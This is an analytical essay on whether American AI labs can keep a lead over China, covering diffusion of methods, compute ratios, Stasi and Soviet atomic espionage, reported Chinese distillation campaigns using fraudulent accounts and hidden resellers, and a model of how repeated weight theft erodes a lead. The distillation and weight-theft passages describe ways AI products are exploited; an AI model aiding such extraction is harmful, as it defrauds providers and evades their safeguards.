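*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that, for anyone who hopes to use a lead for safety work, the present gap matters less than how it would change if American labs slowed down. The paper divides China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part, built on its own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. In a slowdown, the homegrown part would keep improving, but the derived part would have less to draw on, so the lead would shrink more slowly than simply subtracting the months of delay would suggest.

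### Why followers stay close

According to the diffusion argument, no country can keep a technology like AI to itself for long. Ideas spread from one developer to another, and most of the economic and military benefit depends on how widely people use the technology, which the inventor does not control.

Reasoning models show how quickly an important method can spread. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to these models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Raschka calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the first closed model with the same score.

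A rough calculation shows how much the spread of ideas can weaken an advantage in chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) collects estimates of what has driven AI progress. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Combined with better training methods and improvements made after the main training, this growth has had the same effect as multiplying compute by more than 30 every year.

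If the trailing side gets new methods immediately, its models lag only because it has fewer chips. At a 30-fold annual growth rate, an 11-fold increase takes about eight months, so a country with one-eleventh of the leader's compute is about eight months behind. If the trailing side also gets each new method late, by as many months as its models lag, only growth in raw compute helps it catch up, and the lag is much longer.

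| American advantage in compute | Lead if methods spread at once | Lead if methods spread late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 11 to 1 | 8 months | 19 months |

Chips alone would therefore not secure Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months at either ratio. If methods spread freely, a 12-month lead would require an advantage of about 30 to 1, which is plausible only if controls worked so well that China had little besides Huawei's chips. Otherwise, the leader would also have to keep its methods secret, which is difficult in an industry where researchers change jobs and companies publish some of their work.

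The calculation assumes that each country puts the same share of its compute into its best model. In practice, several companies split the American total and use much of it to serve customers. This may be one reason the measured gap is shorter than any in the table. Leaks of chips and model outputs are another.

The second part of the diffusion argument is that if a model a few months old can do most of the work that businesses pay for, a country gains more by spreading it through its economy than by owning the newest one. Ding's history of earlier technologies supports this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, could do many of the same coding and agent tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year.

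Diffusion is a better argument against a lasting economic lead than against a temporary military one, because a narrow advantage can matter more when two sides compete directly. A factory gains from a good model even if its competitor has a better one, but a network's defenders may lose everything to an attacker whose model finds a flaw that theirs missed. AI research may be similar. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle tasks of less than eight hours, and that the closed models' advantage lay in tasks of eight to 12 hours. If the longest tasks contribute most to the next generation of models, even a narrow advantage on them could matter a great deal.

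### How a temporary lead could become permanent

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe conditions under which a short lead could have permanent effects. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, total research effort would start to grow almost as fast as AI's. They think this would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade and then set off explosive industrial growth.

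During those years, governments and companies would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include who may claim resources beyond Earth, what rights digital minds should have, and how to stop whoever controls superintelligence from seizing power over everyone else. To settle such questions in its own favor, a leader would need to be ahead when they came up and strong enough to make its choices last, but it would not have to stay ahead forever.

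A short lead would also matter more in such a period, as Aschenbrenner argues by comparison with the Gulf War. If technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, the 93 days Raschka measured would equal about two and a half years of normal progress.

For a lead to become permanent in this way, AI would have to replace human researchers across most fields, which goes well beyond METR's finding about well-defined tasks at one company. The research would also have to produce usable power quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. China's strength in manufacturing could also offset a deficit in research.

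The trailing side would also have to remain behind until the leader had acted. If the rival were three months behind on the same path, it would go through the same transformation three months later, so the leader's advantage would be permanent only if it used those months to stop the rival or to take something the rival could not take back. Theft of the leader's model weights could eliminate that gap. Finally, the leader would have to be willing to act that quickly, using systems that its own developers might not yet trust.

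Anthropic describes a lock-in of 12 to 24 months as an opportunity, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse regard permanent concentration of power as a danger to prevent. They recommend placing data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain in several democratic countries, which would suit the kind of entente Amodei proposes. But they also want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI. Wide access would make it harder for any one government or company to take over, though it would give up some of the secrecy that a lead of more than a few months seems to require.

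## Stealing and copying technology as a way to balance a stronger state

A trailing state that cannot match the leader's research can try to steal or copy the results. Realists call this internal balancing, because the state adds to its own power instead of looking for allies. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, point out that internal balancing often involves imitating foreign technology, but scholars of international relations had mostly assumed that imitation would work. Waltz, for example, expected the major powers' weapons to become much the same.

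### What a thief saves

Much of the cost of developing a new technology comes from finding out what works. An AI developer has to pay for its failed experiments, while a thief can start from the version that succeeded. An imitator also avoids projects that turn out to be technically impossible, and it can spend the savings on improving the design. Gilli and Gilli give the example of Japan, whose navy in 1905 consisted mostly of British-built warships. Japan bought foreign models, analyzed and tested them, and by 1913 had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

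Theft also avoids two obstacles to balancing that Wohlforth emphasized. An alliance has to coordinate several governments while the leading state watches, but one intelligence service can steal on its own. Neighbors may arm in response to a state that arms openly, but they cannot react to a theft they do not know about. Secret copying therefore suits the economic prebalancing that Layne saw in China.

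When technology is easy to steal, Wohlforth's argument that unipolarity is durable also weakens, because the leader needs a much larger lead before other states decide that balancing is too hard.

### Why stolen designs often fail

Stealing technology may not close the gap with a stronger state, mainly because modern weapons are extremely hard to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. All the parts have to work together, often within tiny tolerances. On one American stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch were enough to make it visible to radar.

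Gilli and Gilli argue that this complexity makes imitation difficult in two ways. The imitator needs laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers nearly as good as the leader's before it can use a stolen design. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and cannot fully write down. An engineer with 30 years in manufacturing may recognize that one design will be easier to build than another without being able to explain why, and a spy who steals the design does not acquire that judgment.

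The Soviet Union ran into the first problem when it tried to copy the quiet propellers of American submarines. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, helped it learn how the United States made them, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to do the same. Moscow then illegally bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba in the early 1980s. A thief that lacks the right equipment can try to obtain it illegally too, as Chinese AI developers have done by smuggling chips.

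Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's imitation of the British battleship *Dreadnought* before the First World War with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany caught up quickly, while China struggled despite foreign investment, global trade and an enormous program of cyber espionage. In an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had been working on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He thought stolen designs were of some use but left most of the work still to be done, and China has had seven years since the interview to continue that work.

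### How far this applies to model weights

Model weights are a finished product, unlike a blueprint, which is a set of instructions for making one. On suitable chips, stolen weights do the same work for a thief as for the developer. The thief benefits from the developer's tacit knowledge without having to acquire it, because that knowledge has already shaped the weights during training. Users of open-weight models benefit in the same way. Publishers of these models usually supply software and documentation that a thief might have to write for itself, but Chinese developers build similar models and have the skills to do so.

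Running a stolen model also takes less specialized equipment than cutting submarine propellers. China can run the model on chips it already uses for its own AI. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run, but would not prevent it from running any.

Gilli and Gilli's argument holds up better for training methods, because researchers have to judge which experiments to try and how to fix a failing training run. It also applies to weapons that use AI, because a stolen model still has to work with sensors, radios and aircraft, and with soldiers trained to use them. Theft would therefore bring the fastest gains in work done almost entirely on computers, such as hacking, programming and AI research.

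That last use could weaken the barrier around training methods. If a model can do much of an AI researcher's work, the stolen file contains some of the developer's know-how, and the thief can use the model to work out more. The plans for a propeller gave no such help. How much a stolen model would help is unknown, but the help should increase as models get better at research.

### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

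The best measurement of how state theft affects a technological gap comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson studied the foreign intelligence records of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes the data and methods. A database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck lists 189,725 pieces of information that informants sent from 1970 to 1989, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for each.

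Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to 16 industries. They calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces with a given amount of labor and capital. They tested whether West Germany's productivity lead in an industry shrank in the three years after East Germany received more stolen information about that industry. They accounted for patents in both countries, the initial productivity gap, and lasting differences between industries.

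The Stasi may have spied hardest in industries where East Germany already expected to catch up or fall behind, which would distort the result. To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson ran one test using only informants who were already active in 1970, and another using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the productivity of 18 other countries relative to West Germany, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

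A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of stolen information reduced the productivity gap between West and East Germany by 7.3 percentage points, according to a summary of Glitz and Meyersson's research by ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. East German productivity was about 35% of West Germany's in 1989, according to the working paper, so the spying would account for about five of those 35 points. The effect estimated in the working paper was less than half as large, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

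In computers and electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, spying slowed the growth of West Germany's productivity lead over East Germany but did not stop it. By the working paper's estimates, West German firms were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989, when they would have been 6.6 times as productive without the espionage.

Most of the benefit of East Germany's spying came from a small number of items. Of the items the Stasi graded, it rated only 2.8% "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Spying also worked best where East Germany was already close to the West German level, and had no clear effect where it was furthest behind. This second result supports Gilli and Gilli's view that a thief needs skill to use what it steals. But both results are bad news for an AI leader, because China is close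 behind and the weights of the best model would be a single, very valuable item.

The spying was also cheap. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. Glitz and Meyersson estimate the benefit at about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. They urge caution about these figures, but even a tenth of the estimated benefit would be many times the budget.

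Spying had the hidden effect of reducing East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer East German patents. In the working paper's simulation, East Germany would have done more of its own research if it had not spied, which would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost by not spying. In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader". OODA Loop also quotes the historian Kristie Macrakis, who says that East Germany successfully copied IBM's leading mainframe computer of the 1960s but got stuck when it turned to advanced memory chips.

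East Germany's spying was also largely a response to Western export controls. As the controls tightened in the 1980s, the country relied more on its informants. Chip controls may have a similar effect on China, by making it more worthwhile to copy American models as training equally good ones becomes harder.

### The distillation campaigns

In AI, the best-documented form of copying is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic calls the unauthorized version "systematic industrial espionage". In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, collected the company's accusations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It reports that Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, which Anthropic says used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts.

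Alibaba accounted for more than 28.8 million of these exchanges in just over six weeks in the spring of 2026. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and the company has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

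US government agencies now make similar accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies hid behind resellers called "transfer stations", which pass on requests without revealing who sent them. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, said it greatly cut the time and cost of training a frontier model, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

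Some dates in this account are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. Answers from these two models could have improved later DeepSeek models, but they cannot explain why R1 was so good when it was released.

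The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more plausible, but it also needs qualifying. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and K3 was public by July 21, so Moonshot had at most six weeks to collect the data and train on it. That is enough time to refine a model late in its training, but probably not to build one. Still, if the agencies are right, some of a leader's newest abilities reached a competitor very quickly.

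Chinese companies can save money by distilling American models, so those that do it are not necessarily trying to balance the United States. But the Chinese state can use the results, and copying affects the balance of power if it makes China stronger, whatever the companies intended. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defense systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). A second Reuters review, of more than 300 documents, found that Chinese organizations used increasingly sophisticated methods to train on the outputs of American models as chip controls tightened (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026).

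### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close partly through talent and partly through distillation and evasion of the chip controls. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks distillation explains less than many people in Washington believe. He attributes R1's gain in efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training. He also credits Moonshot with developing its own method for coordinating many AI agents. He thinks ending the distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

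The timing of changes in the gap weakly supports Fedasiuk. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's index that the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. The lead tripled during a period when, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling American models. But American developers were improving quickly at the time, and the lead might have grown more without distillation. SCSP also warns that the narrowing of the gap does not show what caused it, because test scores cannot distinguish Chinese engineering from copied abilities.

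The volume of copying is also a poor guide to how much it helped. DeepSeek accounted for the fewest Claude exchanges of the four companies, but its R1 brought China closest to the American frontier in SCSP's chart. DeepSeek may have taken more from other developers, and a few well-chosen questions may be worth more than millions of ordinary ones, as the few "very valuable" items were for East Germany. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how many months distillation has taken off the American lead. The evidence suggests that it has helped Chinese developers follow more quickly and cheaply, and that they would still be serious competitors without it.

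### The American response and China's threats

According to Anthropic, by May 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published a memo on distillation attacks, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to address them. On July 21, after Moonshot released K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding watermarks (hidden identifying patterns) from American models in many Chinese models. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Fable without being detected.

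American law does not explicitly forbid distillation. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports a proposed remedy, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would direct the secretary of state to identify organizations that extract models' abilities without permission. A government committee would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply. Hansen admits that a company on the list could open new accounts.

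Fedasiuk would punish the use of fake accounts and hidden resellers, but not the practice of training on another model's answers, which American developers also do. Anyone who can legitimately read a model's answers can turn them into training data. He argues that a ban on the practice would be impossible to enforce and would protect two or three large companies at the expense of every other American developer. Sanctions for the fraud alone would avoid that problem, and he thinks the government already has the legal powers to impose them.

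The three security agencies want developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would harm any honest customers that a developer mistook for distillers. Even perfect detection of suspicious accounts would not stop all distillation. Martindale (2026) explains in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a company can buy records of other people's conversations with a model and train on those, so the developer sees only ordinary users.

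In September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. The United States therefore has to weigh the benefit of slowing the copying of AI abilities against how China might retaliate.

The agencies accuse companies of querying models through accounts, cloud services and resellers, and none of these accusations involves stolen weights. As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is only mildly reassuring, since a careful thief would hide the theft and a victim might not want to disclose it.

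### An illustration: how often a leader can afford to lose its weights

A simple calculation shows how repeated theft could limit a lead. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. The gap is how many months ago the leader's best model was as good as the trailing side's best model is now.

After each theft, the gap falls to *d* months. It does not fall to zero, because the thief needs time to put the model to use and the leader is already working on a better one. Between thefts, the trailing side progresses at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace, so the gap grows by 1 − *r* months every month. It stops growing at a cap of *G* months, perhaps because published research and ordinary access to the leader's products keep the trailing side from falling further behind. Thefts come at random, on average once every *τ* months. The average gap over a long period is then

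*d* + (1 − *r*)*τ* [1 − e^(−(*G* − *d*)/((1 − *r*)*τ*))]

Suppose a theft reduces the gap to three months, the trailing side otherwise moves at half the leader's pace, and the gap cannot exceed 24 months, the top of Anthropic's target range. After a theft, the gap takes 42 months to reach 24 months. If thefts happen once a year on average, most happen long before then, and the average gap is 8.8 months. If they happen once every three years on average, the average gap is 15.4 months.

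| Average time between thefts | Average gap if the trailing side moves at half the leader's pace | Average gap if it moves at 80% of the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 36 months | 15.4 months | 9.8 months |
| No thefts | 24 months | 24 months |

In the half-pace case, the leader could keep an average lead of 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range, without perfect security, as long as its weights were stolen no more than about once every 21 months. But it would still have long periods with a smaller lead. Even if thefts happened only once every three years, the lead would be under 12 months about 39% of the time.

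The last column shows why leaks of training methods, which raise *r*, may matter as much as stolen weights. If leaked methods raised the trailing side's pace from 50% to 80% of the leader's, the leader could keep a 12-month lead only if thefts of its weights were, on average, more than four years apart. Distillation could also raise *r*, since it continuously passes on some of the leader's abilities.

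East Germany's experience suggests that relying on theft can also hold a country back, because it may neglect its own research. If this neglect cut the trailing side's pace from 50% to 40% of the leader's, the average gap with yearly thefts would rise from 8.8 to 9.8 months. Under these assumptions, the trailing side would still gain far more from stealing than it lost by neglecting its own research.

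The formula treats thefts as independent of one another and of the size of the gap. But a leader would probably improve its security after a theft, and a growing gap would give the trailing side more reason to try again. A stolen model that was good at hacking could also help with the next theft.

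## The American atomic monopoly and Soviet espionage, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and remained the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. Spies helped end this monopoly, and no other historical case is closer to the theft of a decisive lead in AI. Monteiro points out that the monopoly did not make the world unipolar. But a lead in AI would, like the American atomic lead, begin in a single technology.

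### What the spies passed on

An atomic bomb needs enough uranium-235 or plutonium to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium has to be made from uranium in a nuclear reactor.

Soviet physicists worked out some of the theory on their own. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, recounts in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated by 1941 that about 10 kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb. The German invasion that June interrupted their work before they could publish the result.

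In October 1941 a secret British report reached Moscow through John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in Britain. It concluded that an atomic bomb was possible and might take two or three years to build. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British were feeding his agents false information. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, saw the report only in late 1942. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

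The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, with the British mission in 1944. Fuchs reported that reactor-made plutonium gives off stray neutrons. If one piece of it is fired into another, as in the simplest design for a uranium bomb, these neutrons start the reaction too early and the bomb loses most of its explosive force. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure, so the problem was new to them. The Americans had solved it with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. By October 1945 Beria had a detailed plan of the implosion bomb, according to the online history *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

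At least two other people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist who used a different courier from Fuchs, and David Greenglass was a machinist. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that the laboratory's security officers listened to phone calls and read mail but caught no spies.

### How Soviet scientists used the information

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Some believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. The scientists had to repeat the work themselves, partly because of this secrecy and partly because of Beria's distrust. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* recounts that Beria told them they would all go "into the cellars" if the stolen material turned out to be a deception. After the 1949 test, Beria asked a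 physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 whether the explosion had looked the same.

The first Soviet bomb nevertheless followed the American plutonium design closely. Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They might have started with the simpler uranium bomb, but the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

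Fuchs could not give the Soviet Union uranium or factories. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Soviet teams searching defeated Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Miners later found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and most of the project's early uranium came from Eastern Europe.

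According to official Soviet figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project in 1951. About half of them mined or searched for uranium, and another 200,000 worked in construction. The weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works together employed about 100,000.

### The forecasts and the test

Most American officials expected the atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Gordin and Steury, 2005) collects many of the forecasts.

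| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
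| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

On August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. It repeated the forecast again on September 20, three weeks after the test, according to declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) for the National Security Archive. By then an American weather plane had picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific, but the analysts who wrote the September forecast were not in contact with the scientists studying the dust. President Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23.

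The analysts' worst mistake was to rely on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside the nuclear industry, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided this was impossible because it exceeded their estimate of Soviet reserves. They also assumed that Western export restrictions were holding back the Soviet project.

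Groves made a different mistake in not expecting Stalin to put the bomb ahead of everything else in a country that had lost some 26 million people in the war. He did understand how much industry a bomb required, and Gordin thinks he was right about what would slow the Soviets down. None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage, and Groves seems to have left it out altogether, although he knew more than anyone about Soviet penetration of his project.

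The 1949 test shocked Washington by coming so early, but it was two years behind the Soviet schedule. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

### How much time the theft saved

Burr, citing Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, says that espionage saved the Soviet Union "a year or two". The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that all the spies together saved about two years. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, and Gordin gives no figure.

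The disagreement is largely about what delayed the project. The Soviets needed both a design and enough plutonium to test a bomb. If the plutonium was going to be late, a stolen design saved the scientists work but did not bring the test forward. Wellerstein leans toward this view. He points out that making the material is most of the work of building a bomb, that the Soviets had to figure out most of that for themselves, and that they redid the rest. Gordin's emphasis on uranium and industry supports the same view.

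The best argument for a larger saving is that Fuchs warned the Soviets that the simpler design for a plutonium bomb would not work before they could have discovered this themselves. After the Americans found this out, they needed more than a year to develop implosion. Without Fuchs, Soviet scientists might have learned it only after their reactors had produced some plutonium to test, and developing implosion would then have delayed the bomb. A saving of one to two years is therefore plausible.

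The monopoly lasted a little over four years. If espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, it shortened the monopoly by between a fifth and a third. Without espionage, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it, so their forecasts may have been reasonable for a rival that did not spy. The date the CIA considered most likely would still have been about two years too late.

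### What the monopoly bought

The American arsenal was small, with nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, according to declassified figures. A study by the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, cited by Holloway, concluded that even the roughly 1,000 bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. In September 1945, Fuchs had reported the American production rates of uranium-235 and plutonium, so Moscow had some basis for estimating how many bombs the United States could have built.

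Stalin concluded that the United States would use the bomb mainly for political pressure, and he resolved not to be intimidated. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with "weak nerves". He did not expect an American attack soon, because the country was demobilizing and tired of war, but he thought another great war was likely in 20 or 30 years. He also gave his own bomb project the highest priority, probably because he believed he could catch up, unlike the weaker states in Wohlforth's argument.

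The American atomic monopoly did not stop Stalin from taking control of Eastern Europe. Between 1945 and 1948, communist governments under Soviet influence took power in Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The United States did not threaten to use atomic bombs to reverse these takeovers. The region supplied much of the uranium for the Soviet bomb that ended the monopoly.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road and rail routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. According to Holloway, Stalin was willing to raise tension but meant to avoid war. The blockade backfired by helping to bring about NATO.

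The bomb may have kept Stalin from going further in Berlin, but the evidence for this is weak. He had other reasons to avoid a war, since his country was in ruins and the United States could outproduce it. Khrushchev also made threats over Berlin and then backed down, around 1960, when the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons. If the outcome was much the same with and without an American monopoly, the monopoly probably was not essential to it.

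Power transition theory suggests that a leader may attack while it is still ahead, and some Americans proposed doing so. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. Truman never adopted such a policy, probably partly because a few dozen bombs could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The mistaken forecasts may also have played a part, since officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had no reason to see 1949 as their last chance to attack.

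Soviet officials tried to guard against an American attack. According to Gordin, it suited them to hint before 1949 that they already had the bomb, and then to keep quiet about their 1949 test until they could build up a stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies may have wanted to help create a balance of power to stop the West from starting a preventive war.

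### Whether the Soviet bomb led to the Korean War

If the monopoly had restrained Stalin, we would expect him to have taken more risks once it ended. In June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet atomic test, North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval and Soviet weapons. Burr writes that the Soviet bomb "emboldened" Stalin to support the invasion. He relies on the Russian scholar Evgenii Bajanov, who gives both the bomb and the communist victory in China as reasons for Stalin's support.

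Stalin had been cautious before the test. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked him for permission to attack the South. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby 2002) quotes the Soviet record of the conversation. Stalin refused because the North's army was not clearly superior, American troops were still in the South, and breaking the agreement that divided Korea would make American intervention more likely. He feared a war with the United States but did not mention atomic bombs in this exchange.

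Kim Donggil (2011), in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn*, rejects the atomic explanation because of the timing. The Soviet leadership refused another request to invade on September 24, 1949, almost four weeks after the test. On October 30 Stalin rebuked his ambassador for failing to restrain the North Koreans, and in December he agreed with Mao Zedong that China needed three to five years of peace. He approved the invasion only on January 30, 1950. Something must have changed his mind in December or January, more than three months after the test.

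Historians have proposed several candidates:

- In a speech on January 12, Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter in Asia. Stalin may have concluded that the United States would not intervene.
- China was negotiating a new treaty with the Soviet Union that month and asked for the return of a railway and two ports. The Chinese historian Shen Zhihua argues that Stalin wanted access to warm-water ports in Korea to replace them.
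- Kim Donggil also starts from the treaty, but argues that Stalin wanted to set China and the United States against each other, which would tie down American forces in Asia and make China more dependent on him.

Kim Donggil's theory that Stalin wanted the Americans to intervene relies partly on a telegram from August 1950. This is weak evidence because they had intervened two months earlier, and Stalin had good reason to present the result as part of a plan. Weathersby, by contrast, describes Stalin as fearing that the war might spread and being surprised when the danger receded.

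The timing shows that the bomb was not enough to make Stalin approve the invasion, but it could still have been one of his reasons. A Soviet record of his April 1950 talks with Kim Il Sung, later published by Russian scholars, lists the Soviet bomb among the reasons he expected the United States to stay out. The bomb had little direct military value, since according to Burr the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. Stalin also told Kim that Soviet forces would not fight if the Americans intervened. The bomb probably made him somewhat more willing to take a risk that events in China had made attractive. If so, the early loss of the monopoly did real harm, though nobody can say whether the invasion would have happened if the monopoly had lasted longer.

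### The American response in 1950

The United States responded to the loss of its monopoly by trying to regain a lead. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the country would develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. In April, an interagency report, NSC 68, rejected preventive war and called for a huge increase in military spending to offset the Soviet bomb. Truman later agreed to pay for much of the buildup because of the Korean War.

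Soviet hydrogen bomb research was already under way. In 1948 Fuchs had passed on an early American concept, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the subject. Only Zeldovich's group received the stolen material. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with the first Soviet design that worked, which the Soviets tested in August 1953. The American concept turned out to be a dead end, so stealing unfinished research may have slowed the Soviets down.

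The Independent's review of Holloway's book concludes that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb. That may be true, but Truman's decision seems to have sped it up. In the summer of 1949, Soviet scientists recommended going ahead, but Beria did nothing until Truman's announcement. He then immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within the month.

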